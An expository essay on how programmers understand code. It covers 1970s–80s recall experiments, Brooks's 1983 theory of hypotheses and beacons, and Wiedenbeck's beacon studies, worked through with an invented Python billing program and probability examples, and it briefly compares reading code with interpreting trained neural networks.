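# Hypotheses and beacons in program comprehension, and whether neural networks can be read the same way

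## What there is to read, and what was known before 1983

Program comprehension is working out what a computer program does and how, usually from code that someone else wrote. Psychologists and computer scientists were running experiments on it by the 1970s. In 1983 Ruven Brooks proposed that a programmer guesses what a program is for and then looks in the code for telltale fragments, or beacons, that support the guess. Since about 2020 other researchers have been trying to work out what trained neural networks compute, and they also rely on signs they have learned to recognise.

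The person reading a program is usually a maintainer who has to change it after its author has gone. Some of these programs are very old. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, scored 69 ageing government systems on their need for replacement. Two of the eleven with the highest scores belong to the Treasury and are 59 and 51 years old, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). They run on COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and on assembly code, which is very close to the processor's own instructions. Fewer and fewer people have the skills to support either.

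Code can also be written by a machine. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small Java task by hand and another with the help of a large language model. The experimenters then planted errors in the code and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found errors 20% faster in code they had written themselves, and found 11% more of them. The tasks were single functions, so the size of the gap in a real system is unknown. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up when teams accept working code before anyone can explain it.

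### Source code, and what compiling removes

Source code is the text that programmers write. Part of it is there for the machine and part of it for people. These few lines, in the language Python, show both:

```
# find the highest grade
best = grades[0]
for g in grades:
    if g > best:
        best = g
```

The top line is a comment, a remark that the machine ignores. `best`, `grades` and `g` are identifiers, names that the programmer chose. The machine would do exactly the same with other names:

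```
a = b[0]
for c in b:
    if c > a:
        a = c
```

A reader can still work out that this code finds the largest item in a list, but only from the loop, the comparison and the way one value overwrites another. The reader can no longer tell that the items are grades.

Compiling does something similar to a whole program. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor can run. In the binary, a variable is a memory address or a slot in the processor. The comments are gone, and so are most of the names, except for some that other programs need to find a function or that the developer told the compiler to keep in a table for debugging. The steps of the computation remain, though the compiler may have rearranged them.

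### Recall experiments, 1976 to 1981

Most of the early evidence on what practised readers get out of code comes from memory tests. Chess researchers had found that masters can reconstruct far more of a real game position after a brief look than weaker players, and that most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Shneiderman (1976), in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*, ran a similar test with programs in FORTRAN, then a standard language for scientific computing. Seventy-nine people had three minutes to memorise a 20-line program and four minutes to write it back. They did the same with 17 shuffled lines from another program. A line counted only if it matched the original exactly and stood in roughly the right place.

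| Experience | People | Correct lines, working program (of 20) | Correct lines, shuffled program (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of a FORTRAN course | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| End of that course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking more advanced courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The working program reads 40 numbers, splits them at a threshold, and keeps a count and a running total for each side. A reader who understands this can remember that one sentence and rebuild many of the lines from it. Psychologists call this chunking, which means grouping several items so that they can be remembered as one.

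Critics objected that the two listings came from different programs of different lengths. Shneiderman repeated the test in 1975 with a single 74-line program, in proper order for half the people and shuffled for the rest, and got a weaker result. Experienced graduate students reproduced 24.8 lines of the working version and 18.9 of the shuffled one. Nonprogrammers reproduced 13.1 and 10.1, a difference too small to rule out chance. Shneiderman had hoped for a stronger result and blamed the program's many near-identical lines, which people could write down for easy credit. Proper order also helped both groups by about 30%, so this second test is poor evidence that it helps experts more.

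The mistakes in the first test are more informative than the scores. Experienced programmers often wrote back a program that did the same job, but with statements reordered where the order made no difference, or with a variable renamed throughout. Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, concluded that these people had remembered what the program did rather than its text, and had then written new FORTRAN to match.

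The model that Shneiderman and Mayer built on this separates two kinds of knowledge. Syntactic knowledge covers a particular language's rules, such as where the semicolon goes; people learn it by rote and forget it easily. Semantic knowledge covers ideas that carry over between languages, from what an array is, to how to swap two values, to how a binary search works. To understand a program, a reader recognises what small groups of statements do, joins these chunks into larger ones, and continues until the whole program is covered. In *Source Code Comprehension*, a review of the field's theories, Wyrich (2023) traces this bottom-up model to Shneiderman and Mayer's paper. The model explains little about readers who start with an expectation, whom Brooks would later describe.

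Meaningful variable names and comments help readers too, at least in short programs. In tests that Shneiderman and Mayer report, computer science students answered questions about FORTRAN programs of 20 to 50 statements. Students given meaningful variable names did better than those given meaningless ones, and comments also helped. A later test compared two styles of comment in a 26-line program, with 30 students for each. Students modified and recalled the program better with a five-line block at the top that described it in general terms than with comments scattered through the code that restated what the next line or two did.

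They also tried dividing a program into subroutines, separate blocks that the main program calls by name. Thirty students of one assembly language scored 89.5 out of 100 on a comprehension test when each subroutine had a clear function, 77.3 when the program had no subroutines, and 67.9 when the divisions were arbitrary. These differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a second class, working on another machine, did best with no subroutines. If the first class's result holds, arbitrary divisions hurt comprehension more than having none, because readers expect a subroutine to have a purpose and these had none.

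*Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues, 1981) is probably the best-known recall study of programmers. The researchers showed people a 31-line ALGOL W program for two minutes, gave them three minutes to write down what they remembered, and repeated this five times. The 53 participants were 24 beginners, 23 intermediates who had just finished a first course in ALGOL W, and six experts who taught it. Half of each group saw the program in normal order and half saw the same lines scrambled. Adding up the published recall rates for each line gives about 18 lines for the experts on the fifth attempt at the normal version, 13 for the intermediates and 7 for the beginners. The difference between experts and beginners was not significant for the scrambled version.

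Which lines people remembered matters more here than how many. Everyone recalled short lines such as the opening BEGIN. Experts and intermediates also recalled the start of a nested loop that reads in a table, a construction they had met many times. Experts recalled parts of a later loop that swaps two columns of the table as well. Two of the three experts recalled the middle line of that swap, compared with one of twelve intermediates and no beginners. Three experts per version is a very small sample for a claim about expertise.

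In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues had 22 people learn 21 ALGOL W keywords, such as IF and WHILE, and recite them 25 times. From the order of recital they inferred which words each person grouped together. Experts and beginners grouped different words, though by the researchers' measures the experts' groupings were no more organised or deeply nested. All eight experts kept CASE next to OF, which belong together in the language, and no beginner did. Beginners seem to have grouped words by first letter or strung them into little stories. The experts' groupings were also far more alike than the beginners'. As the researchers warn, this is a correlation and does not prove that learning the groupings makes anyone a better programmer.

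Experts keep some of their advantage even in scrambled code. In the 1976 table, the last column does rise, though only from 4.1 to 6.4. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, and found that experts keep a moderate lead on scrambled material. In the six programming samples, the correlation between expertise and recall was .36. Published studies probably overstate the effect, since correcting for missing weak results lowered the figure for all fields from .41 to .29. Their explanation is that shuffling destroys the large structures but leaves some small familiar patterns intact by chance, and experts know more of these.

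One of those six samples is Beth Adelson's 1981 experiment, in which ten people saw lines of code in random order for 20 seconds. According to Wyrich's summary, experts recalled larger chunks than novices did, and the chunks were based more on meaning than on syntax.

So experts remember what code does, and most of their advantage depends on structure they have met before. They keep some of that advantage even when the code is scrambled. If Sala and Gobet are right about the cause, an expert can recognise a familiar fragment in a listing that does nothing sensible as a whole, so recognising a fragment does not guarantee that it has its usual function there.

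It is less certain how far any of this measures understanding. In *An experiment using memorization/reconstruction as a measure of programmer ability*, Di Persio, Isbister and Shneiderman (1980) offered evidence that recall predicts a programmer's ability, but Shneiderman and Mayer had listed the link between recall and comprehension as still needing validation. Wyrich notes that researchers have still not agreed on a definition of code comprehension, and that the few studies comparing common measures of it mostly find that they do not correlate.

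### A trained network as something to read

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The calculation runs in layers, and much of each layer consists of simple units, or neurons. A neuron takes values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero:

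a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. After training the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

A training program, not a person, sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps a great many times. Afterwards, a researcher can print every weight and activation and still have no idea what any of them is for.

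Many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, and the direction for a feature is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

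Most current language models are transformers, networks that treat a text as a row of positions, each holding a word or a piece of one. Their attention heads move information between positions. For each position i, a head computes a share Aᵢⱼ for every position j it can draw on, and the shares add up to one. The head then sends position i the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information it takes from position j. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of such computations.

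People wrote the training program and the plan of the network's layers, and that code is as readable as any other, but much the same code can produce a translator or a chess player, depending on the data. Nobody wrote the weights for a reader. They have no identifiers or comments, which is one reason some researchers compare them to a binary. When a paper mentions a "date feature", the name is the researcher's own and records a hypothesis, whereas the name `best` in the little program above was chosen by someone who knew what the variable was for. Programmers also learn their habits from one another, so the same loops turn up in many programs, and the experts of 1981 had learned to recognize them. Researchers have to examine networks to find out whether training produces patterns that recur as reliably.

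With code or with a network, then, the reader sees something familiar and infers a function from it. How much such a cue is worth depends on its diagnostic strength, meaning how much more often it appears with the structure it signals than without it. Bayes' rule puts this as a multiplication:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue | structure) / P(cue | no structure)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of sorting routines exchange two values inside a loop, and 10% of all other routines do too. Seeing such an exchange then multiplies the odds of a sort by eight. But if only one routine in twenty sorts, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, and a reader who concludes "this sorts" from the exchange alone will be right about 30% of the time. The recall studies showed that experienced readers recognise familiar pieces of code, but they didn't measure such rates, and they left open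 when a recognisable cue justifies a conclusion about function. That question applies as much to networks as to programs.

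## Brooks's model of 1983: from a guess to the code

Ruven Brooks first studied how people write programs. Brooks (1975), in *A Model of Human Cognitive Behavior in Writing Code for Computer Programs*, divided the work into understanding, planning and coding, and built a computer model of the coding. The model was a production system, a set of rules of the form "in this situation, do that", and it reproduced the way one experienced programmer generated code for 23 FORTRAN problems. His 1977 paper, *Towards a theory of the cognitive processes in computer programming*, kept the three parts but renamed planning "method-finding". In it he complained that most studies of programmers had no theory behind them, and he again gave an explicit model only for coding.

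Brooks turned next to how people read programs, in a software engineering conference paper, *Using a Behavioral Theory of Program Comprehension in Software Engineering* (1978). He followed it with *A theoretical analysis of the role of documentation in the comprehension* (1982). Later researchers cite the version of his theory in *Towards a theory of the comprehension of computer programs* (1983), a twelve-page journal article that he wrote while working for the telephone company ITT in Connecticut. He wanted to explain why some programs are harder to understand than others, and why the same program can be easy for one reader and hard for another.

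### Programming as a chain of mappings

The theory starts with how programs are written. A programmer begins with a problem in the world, in what Brooks called the task domain, and usually goes through several steps to get from there to statements in a programming language.

Vans (1996), in *A Multi-Level Code Comprehension Model for Large Scale Software*, illustrates this with a company that wants enough stock to avoid back-orders, but not so much that the goods go obsolete. The programmer gives the physical goods part numbers. The cost of holding them includes overheads such as storage, which take some accounting to work out. The accounting leads to equations, and the equations to code. Vans counts four domains: inventories, accounting, mathematics and the programming language. Each has its own objects, operations, and rules about the order in which the operations can happen. The programmer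 also has to know the mappings, which are the correspondences between one domain and the next. The programmer builds a chain of these mappings, and a later reader comprehends the program by rebuilding all or part of the chain from what the programmer left behind.

The rest of this section uses one small invented program. It is in Python, and its name is `overdue`.

```
 1  import csv
 2
 3  TERMS = 30
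 4
 5  accounts = []
 6  for name, owed, age in csv.reader(open("ledger.csv")):
 7      accounts.append([name, float(owed), int(age) - TERMS])
 8
 9  for i in range(len(accounts)):
10      for j in range(len(accounts) - 1 - i):
11          if accounts[j][2] < accounts[j + 1][2]:
12              accounts[j], accounts[j + 1] = accounts[j + 1], accounts[j]
13
14  for name, owed, late in accounts:
15      if late <= 0:
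16          break
17      owed = owed + 5 * (late // 30)
18      print(f"{name}: {owed:.2f} due, {late} days late")
```

Each row of the file holds a customer's name, the amount owed, and the number of days since the invoice went out. Line 7 subtracts the 30 days customers have to pay, leaving the number of days late. Lines 9 to 12 compare neighbouring accounts and swap any that are out of order, until the most overdue are at the top. (Python counts from zero, so `[2]` picks out the third value, the days late.) The last five lines print a reminder for each late customer and stop at the first one who is not late.

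The idea of a late payer passes through several domains before it becomes this code. In ordinary life, it is someone who should have paid by now. In bookkeeping, it is an account whose invoice is older than the agreed terms allow. In the algorithm, it is an item whose third value is above zero, and in Python, it is an item for which the test on line 15 fails. A reader who knows Python but no bookkeeping can see that line 7 subtracts 30, but not why the number is 30 or when it should change.

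Brooks made a similar point about a program that calculates cargo rates. A programmer modifying its algorithm must first learn about the objects and operations the algorithm deals with, and then how these appear in the programming language. If the results are sensitive to arithmetic precision, the programmer must also learn something about the hardware. So for Brooks, a reader who can say what every statement does may still not understand the program.

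### The first guess

In Brooks's theory, comprehension begins before the reader looks at any code. The reader forms a primary hypothesis, a rough overall claim about what the program does, as soon as they learn anything about its purpose. According to Brooks, the program's name or a short description is often enough. Someone who works in an accounts department and hears the name `overdue` will probably guess that the program is for collecting unpaid bills, while a librarian might guess that it is for tracking late books.

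A guess this general is impossible to check directly, because no single line of code corresponds to "chases unpaid bills". The reader has to work out what else would be true if the guess were right, using knowledge of the task and of programming. One of the fullest accounts of this step is by Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, who was designing a software tool to help maintainers read code. He describes the hypotheses as a tree with the primary hypothesis at its root. For `overdue`, the accounts clerk's tree might look like this:

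```
It chases customers who pay late
    It gets hold of the accounts
        It reads them from a file
        It works out how late each one is
    It puts the worst cases first
        It sorts the accounts by days late
    It tells someone about them
        It prints a reminder for each late customer
```

The reader works through the tree depth-first, following one branch down to something checkable before starting on the next. With the tree above, the clerk would settle where the accounts come from before thinking about sorting. Both Tiemens and O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, explain that which branch comes first depends on why the person is reading the program. Tiemens adds that the choice may just be personal preference.

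A branch ends when a hypothesis is specific enough for the reader to look for evidence of it in the code. "It gets hold of the accounts" is too vague, but "it reads them from a file" means the program has to open a file somewhere, and the reader can search for the statement that does so.

The depth-first order is one of the more doubtful parts of the model. In debugging experiments that Vans describes, Iris Vessey found that experts tended to form a broad view of the program first and refine their hypotheses as they learned more. This doesn't refute Brooks, because finding a fault is a different task from understanding a program for its own sake, but it is a reason not to treat the order of search as settled.

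### Looking for beacons

Brooks called these visible traces beacons and defined them as sets of features that "typically indicate the occurrence of certain structures or operations". The usual example is the beacon for a sort, which is a pair of nested loops with code inside the inner one that compares two elements and swaps them. Lines 9 to 12 of `overdue` fit this description exactly.

Names can be beacons as well. von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, list both a swap inside a loop and a procedure with the name Sort as beacons for sorting. Most Python programmers today would replace lines 9 to 12 with one line:

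```
accounts.sort(key=lambda a: a[2], reverse=True)
```

This puts the accounts in the same order. It has no visible loop or swap, so the beacon is now the word `sort`.

Tiemens describes the search as broad. The reader scans the code for beacons that belong to the current hypothesis, but also notices unusually strong beacons unrelated to it. Suppose the clerk is looking for the place where `overdue` opens its file and notices that line 12 swaps two accounts. The swap has nothing to do with files, but it is familiar, so the clerk remembers it and has less to reread when the question of order comes up later. Noticing a beacon also affects which hypotheses the reader forms. According to Tiemens, a reader who has noticed a sort beacon is strongly inclined to form a hypothesis that involves sorting.

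Finding a beacon can also make a hypothesis more exact. The clerk expected the program to sort the accounts in some way. Line 11 shows that it compares days late, and the direction of the comparison shows that the largest value comes first. The hypothesis becomes that the program sorts the accounts by days late, from most to least.

### How much a swap is worth

In Tiemens's account, a beacon indicates a structure only with some degree of confidence, and the same operation can indicate more than one. For example, code that exchanges two values may be part of a sort or an undo function.

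By Bayes' rule, as before, a swap is weak evidence where sorts are rare. It is also weak where other code often contains swaps. The calculation is again an illustration with invented numbers and is not Brooks's own mathematics. Suppose a reader gives the hypothesis "this code sorts" a probability of 0.2 before looking. Suppose also that 90% of sorts contain a swap, and that 5% of other code does. If the reader finds a swap, the probability becomes:

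P(sort | swap) = (0.90 × 0.2) / (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that swaps are more common elsewhere, and that 30% of other code has one:

P(sort | swap) = (0.90 × 0.2) / (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The swap looks the same in both cases, and sorts contain it equally often. Its diagnostic strength is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in the first case and 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 in the second, only because it is more common in the second case in code that does not sort, which the reader isn't thinking about at that moment.

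| Share of other code with a swap | Diagnostic strength | Probability of a sort after finding a swap | Probability of a sort after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

This is a good reason to define a beacon as a set of features, as Brooks did. Programs also swap values when they reverse a list or shuffle a pack of cards, but in those cases they usually don't compare the two values first. If 30% of other code contains a swap and only 5% contains a swap that depends on a comparison, a reader who insists on seeing the comparison too gets the stronger evidence. (This assumes that the comparison is there in 90% of sorts as well.)

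A beacon's diagnostic strength also changes with programmers' habits. When people wrote their own sorts, about 90% of sorts may have contained a swap. Where nearly everyone calls a ready-made `sort`, perhaps only 10% do. If 5% of other code also contains a swap, the beacon's strength is 2, and finding a swap raises the probability that the code is a sort from 0.2 to only 0.33. A reader who learned to trust swaps in older code would be overconfident in this newer code.

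### Binding the code to the hypotheses

Once the reader is satisfied that a hypothesis holds, the next step is binding, which means assigning particular lines of code to it. Those lines now have an explanation, and the reader goes back to a hypothesis that is still open. For `overdue`, the clerk might arrive at the following:

| Hypothesis | Beacon that supports it | Lines bound to it |
|---|---|---|
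| It reads the accounts from a file | a call to `open` | 1, 5–7 |
| It works out how late each one is | a subtraction from the age of the invoice | 3, 7 |
| It sorts the accounts by days late | a comparison and a swap inside two loops | 9–12 |
| It prints a reminder for each late customer | `print` inside a loop | 14–16, 18 |

Line 7 appears twice because it stores the account and calculates the days late. Line 17 does not appear. It adds 5 to the debt for every full 30 days the customer is late, and nothing in the clerk's tree led the clerk to expect that.

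According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, a hypothesis in Brooks's theory can fail for three reasons. The reader may find no code that supports it, may be confused because one piece of code fits several hypotheses, or may find code they can't explain. Line 17 is an example of code the reader can't explain. Line 7 could cause confusion because it has two explanations, though here they are compatible.

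A wrong binding can do damage even when every line is bound to something. Suppose the clerk binds lines 9 to 12 to "it makes the list look tidy", and someone then asks for the reminders in alphabetical order. Line 16 stops the loop at the first customer who isn't late, which works only if the sort puts all the late ones first. A clerk who thinks the sort is only for tidiness could change it without seeing the problem, and the program would then silently skip every late customer after the first punctual one.

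### When something is left over

According to Tiemens, a reader left with unbound code or hypotheses can either adopt different hypotheses or change the bindings. For line 17, the clerk could add a new hypothesis, "it charges a late fee", which is right. Or the clerk could stretch an existing hypothesis to cover the line, deciding that it has something to do with preparing the amount for printing.

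Brooks's model predicts that readers are more likely to keep reinterpreting the code to fit their existing hypotheses than to drop them, because people can rarely think of many alternatives that would account for the same behaviour. Tiemens gives the example of a program that prints numbers in ascending order. A reader who knows this will be confident that the program contains a sort, and is unlikely to drop the idea just because no sort beacon turns up straight away.

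This may sound like stubbornness, but it can be reasonable. Take the invented figures again, with swaps in 90% of sorts and 5% of other code. A reader who has seen the output of `overdue`, with the latest payers at the top, might start with a probability of 0.95 that it sorts. If this reader searches the whole program and finds no swap, the calculation in odds is:

19 × (0.10 / 0.95) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 0.67, so it makes sense to keep looking. A reader who started from 0.2 would be down to 0.03 and should give up. The confident reader may still be wrong. If `ledger.csv` is already in order, `overdue` could print the latest payers first without sorting anything.

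A wrong primary hypothesis is a bigger problem when the code can be made to fit it. The librarian who guessed that `overdue` was about books could explain every line of the listing without meeting a contradiction. `name` would be the borrower, `age` the number of days since the loan, `TERMS` the length of a loan, and `owed` the fine so far. Line 17 would increase the fine every 30 days, which is a better explanation of that line than the clerk had at first. Evidence against the guess would have to come from outside the listing, perhaps from a row in `ledger.csv` where somebody owes 40,000.

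Tiemens says that a reader has completely understood a program if the primary hypothesis and all the subsidiary ones are correct and the code binds to them completely and uniquely. The librarian can check the binding, but there is no separate check on whether the primary hypothesis is correct. A reader who feels that everything fits may take that feeling as proof that the hypothesis is correct.

Vessey's results, again as Vans reports them, suggest that experts abandon questionable hypotheses more easily than novices do. If so, Brooks's prediction that programmers are reluctant to change their minds may describe novices better than experts.

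### Four kinds of variation

Brooks designed the model to explain four kinds of variation in how hard programs are to understand. Tiemens sets out how it does this.

Some of the variation comes from what the program does. A program about nuclear physics is harder to understand than one about invoices because its top-level hypotheses are more complex and there may be more domains between the physics and the code. Documents that explain these intermediate domains are usually rarer than documents about the task itself. `overdue` is easy in this respect because anyone who has received a bill knows most of what they need to guess its structure.

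Two programs that perform the same calculation can also differ in how hard their text is to understand. It is easier to bind a hypothesis to lines that stand together than to scattered ones. The programming language also matters. To confirm that a variable `PI` always holds 3.1415, a reader of Pascal, then a popular teaching language, can look for a declaration that makes it constant. In COBOL, the reader has to check that no later statement changes it. Python requires the same check, because the capitals in `TERMS` are only a convention and any later line can assign a new value. The check takes a few seconds in an 18-line program but could take much longer in a large one.

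How much a reader needs to understand also depends on their purpose. Someone fixing a mistake in the output format can ignore whole branches of the tree. A programmer adding a currency sign to the reminders needs line 18 and very little else, and can do the job well while knowing almost nothing about how `overdue` sorts. Any test of comprehension therefore depends on what the experimenter asked people to do.

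Readers also differ in what they know. Knowledge of the task improves their primary hypothesis and the ones just below it, and knowledge of programming helps them find beacons and bind code. The accounts clerk will recognise `TERMS` immediately but may struggle with the nested loops, while an experienced programmer who has never sent an invoice will quickly see the sort but may wonder what the 30 means.

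Shaft and Vessey provided later evidence on this last point in *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* (1995), a study of 24 professional programmers reading programs from familiar and unfamiliar domains. The programmers read more top-down when they knew the domain and more bottom-up when they didn't. Brooks would expect the first finding, but the second fits awkwardly with his view of bottom-up reading.

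### How top-down the model is

Brooks accepted that people sometimes work from individual lines towards larger meanings, as in Shneiderman and Mayer's model. He called this "a degenerate special case of a more powerful process", in which people refine hypotheses from the top down. Most later writers therefore classify his model as top-down.

O'Brien notes that in 1991 Robson and colleagues described Brooks's model as a bottom-up approach, in which the reader uses beacons in the source code to form an initial hypothesis. O'Brien disagrees, because in Brooks's theory the first hypothesis often comes from the program's name alone. O'Brien is right about the starting point, but Robson and colleagues are right that beacons sometimes produce hypotheses as well as confirm them. Vans gives the example of a procedure named `FCFS`, which may lead a reader to suspect that an operating system schedules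 its processes first come, first served. The strong beacon that the clerk noticed by accident works in the same way.

Vans makes the opposite complaint, that in Brooks's model understanding grows only from the problem to the program. This seems too strong given her own `FCFS` example. Her other objections carry more weight. She finds the model vague about how a reader's knowledge is organised. Brooks's 1975 model of coding would be harder to fault for this, because it had to run as a computer program. She also objects that in the 1983 model every change in a reader's understanding has to come from a hypothesis, although people can also learn by working through code systematically or by relating one description of it to another.

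It isn't obvious what observation would count against Brooks on this last point. A programmer who reads `overdue` line by line without knowing its purpose could still be forming very small hypotheses, such as "this variable probably counts something". If such guesses count, almost any reading is hypothesis-driven and the claim is not very informative. The claim is more informative if it means that readers normally start by guessing the purpose of the whole program and use that guess to direct their search. Shaft and Vessey's result suggests that this depends on whether the reader knows the domain, and later models combine top-down and bottom-up reading for reasons like this.

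The claim about beacons is easier to test, because it concerns particular lines. If experienced programmers rely on beacons, they should notice and remember line 12 of a program like `overdue` better than the lines around it. Susan Wiedenbeck soon tested this by asking people to recall programs they had briefly studied.

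## Experiments on beacons, 1985 to 2002

In *Novice/Expert Differences in Programming Skills* (1985), Susan Wiedenbeck had novices and experts make timed decisions about short segments of code. The experts were faster and more accurate, and she argued that long practice makes this kind of low-level recognition automatic. Brooks's theory depends on something like this, because readers can scan a whole listing for beacons only if recognising one takes very little effort. But Wiedenbeck showed the segments one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether experts pick out the informative lines in a complete program.

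### Recall of beacon lines, 1986

She studied that question in *Beacons in Computer Program Comprehension* (1986), where she treated a beacon as a line of code that typically indicates a particular structure or operation. Brooks had described beacons as sets of features, which may span several lines, but lines are much easier to count. Experts and novices studied a program briefly and then recalled as much of it as they could. She assumed that people remember best the parts that mattered most for understanding.

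Tiemens gives these recall rates:

| | Beacon lines | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Experts recalled more beacon lines than novices did, and they recalled beacon lines better than other lines. They led novices by 64 percentage points on beacon lines and by 17 points on other lines, but the 17-point lead was not significant. If experts just had better memories for code, the two leads should have been closer together.

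Tiemens gives two reasons to doubt that the novices avoided beacons, though their figures seem to suggest it. First, lines containing only a marker such as `begin` or `end`, which opens or closes a block of code, counted as non-beacon lines and are very easy to remember. Second, novices tended to recall the program from the top, whereas many of the beacon lines were deep inside it.

Those two habits could produce the whole difference by themselves. Take an invented program of 20 lines, in which four beacon lines all come late. Of the other 16, six are `begin` or `end`, five are ordinary lines near the top, and five are ordinary lines further down. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of remembering any `begin`, `end` or early line, and a 10% chance of remembering anything else, beacon or not. The novice will recall 10% of the beacon lines. For the others, the expected rate is:

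(11 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.10) / 16 = 4.9 / 16 ≈ 31%

This is close to the real novices' 13% and 30%, even though the imaginary novice ignores whether a line is a beacon. So the real results are no evidence that novices avoid beacons, and they aren't good evidence about novices and beacons in general.

The same problems make the experts' result more convincing. They remembered the beacon lines better even though the easy `begin` and `end` lines should have raised their score for non-beacon lines too, and the beacons were just as deep in the program for them. A fairer comparison would match each beacon line with an ordinary line of similar length and depth, and the difference in the experts' recall might well then be larger than 30 points.

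There is a different difficulty with the 77%. In most languages of the time, a swap took three lines and a temporary variable:

```
temp := a[j];
a[j] := a[j + 1];
a[j + 1] := temp
```

A practised programmer can remember these three lines as a single chunk and still get credit for all three. The score is a fair measure of how well the experts could reproduce the program, but it overestimates how many separate things they remembered.

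The experts may have reconstructed the swap instead of remembering it. Suppose an expert works out from the nested loops that the program sorts, forgets the details, and has to write the program down a few minutes later. Sorting by exchange requires a swap, so the expert writes one. The swap would then appear in the recall because the expert had understood the program, even though it had not helped the expert understand it. Shneiderman's experienced programmers had already shown how easily this happens by writing back programs that did the right job with different variable names.

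Tiemens reports that experts sometimes remembered only the general class of what they had seen. They knew there had been a sort but not which kind, for example a shellsort. A shellsort first compares items that are far apart in the list, then repeats the process with smaller and smaller gaps. Someone who rebuilds a shellsort from the bare idea of "a sort" will probably write a simpler one that compares neighbours. A scorer could therefore check whether the recalled swap uses the right gap, which would show that the person remembered the line. Someone who swaps neighbours instead has probably made the line up from general knowledge.

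Other researchers tried measures that depend less on reproducing a program from memory. According to the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension experiments, Schmidt (1986) showed people a program one line at a time, recorded how long they spent on each line, and then tested recall, recognition and comprehension. Experienced programmers connected related statements more quickly than novices did. The results gave some support for using recall to measure comprehension, but they didn't show which lines helped people understand the program.

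Davies (1994), in the same appendix, tested recognition. Novices, intermediates and experts memorised programs, then saw single lines and said whether each came from the program. Some of the lines were "focal", meaning more important. Participants in such a test don't have to reproduce a swap, but a person who remembers only that the program was a sort can still say yes to any plausible one. The false lines therefore need to include swaps that would have fitted the program but were not in it. Davies concluded that experts organise their knowledge of a program around its focal parts, and that novices lack the complete structures for doing so.

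### Disguised and planted beacons, 1991

A better way to test whether readers use a beacon is to change it and see how their understanding changes. Wiedenbeck did this in *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension* (1991), a set of four studies with novice and advanced programmers. Wiedenbeck and Scholtz had already linked beacons to this early stage in a two-page note, *Beacons an initial program comprehension* (1989).

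The appendix describes the designs of the four studies. In the first, people read programs that either contained beacons or had their beacons disguised. The second compared prototypical programs, meaning programs written in the usual way, with programs that were not. In the third, Wiedenbeck planted a false beacon in some of the programs. After reading, participants described what the program did, rated their confidence that they understood it, and recalled it. The fourth used one correct version of a program and three versions with lines missing. Participants described what the program did and explained anything they thought was wrong with it.

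A beacon can be disguised without changing what a program does. Here is the sort from `overdue`, simplified to work on a plain list of numbers, with the largest first:

```
for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(len(a) - 1 - i):
        if a[j] < a[j + 1]:
            a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
```

The last two lines could also read as follows:

```
        big = max(a[j], a[j + 1])
        small = min(a[j], a[j + 1])
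        a[j] = big
        a[j + 1] = small
```

The list ends up in the same order, but the familiar comparison and exchange are gone. A reader who goes through the code line by line can still find out that the program sorts, but can't rely on the usual pattern to recognize it. (The example is illustrative and does not come from Wiedenbeck's materials.)

Wiedenbeck found that programmers use beacons when they first try to understand a program, and that beacons can reduce the need to study the code closely or run it in their heads. Advanced programmers used beacons better and relied on them more than novices did. These findings fit the 1986 recall results and are better evidence, because they concern what people said the program did, not only which lines they could reproduce.

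Disguising a beacon unavoidably makes the code stranger. In the example above, the disguised version is also two lines longer and introduces two new variables. If people understand it less well, the cause may be the missing beacon or just the extra work of reading it. Comparing prototypical and unusual programs has the same weakness, since an unusual program differs from a prototypical one in more than one way.

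Planting a false beacon avoids most of this problem. Wiedenbeck found that false beacons tended to mislead programmers about what a program does. Extra or awkward code might make readers slow or unsure, but it would not by itself lead them to a particular wrong answer. If a program contains a false beacon for sorting and readers say that it sorts, the beacon is the most likely reason. This is probably the period's most important result for the claim that readers infer function from beacons.

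It also means that relying on beacons can mislead programmers. An advanced programmer who recognises a swap saves time by not tracing the loops, and in ordinary code this usually works. But the programmer also skips the tracing when the swap is misleading and tracing would have helped. Whether it is unwise to read this way depends on how often misleading code occurs. An experiment with a false beacon in half of the programs can show what readers do when they meet one, but not how often the habit misleads them at work.

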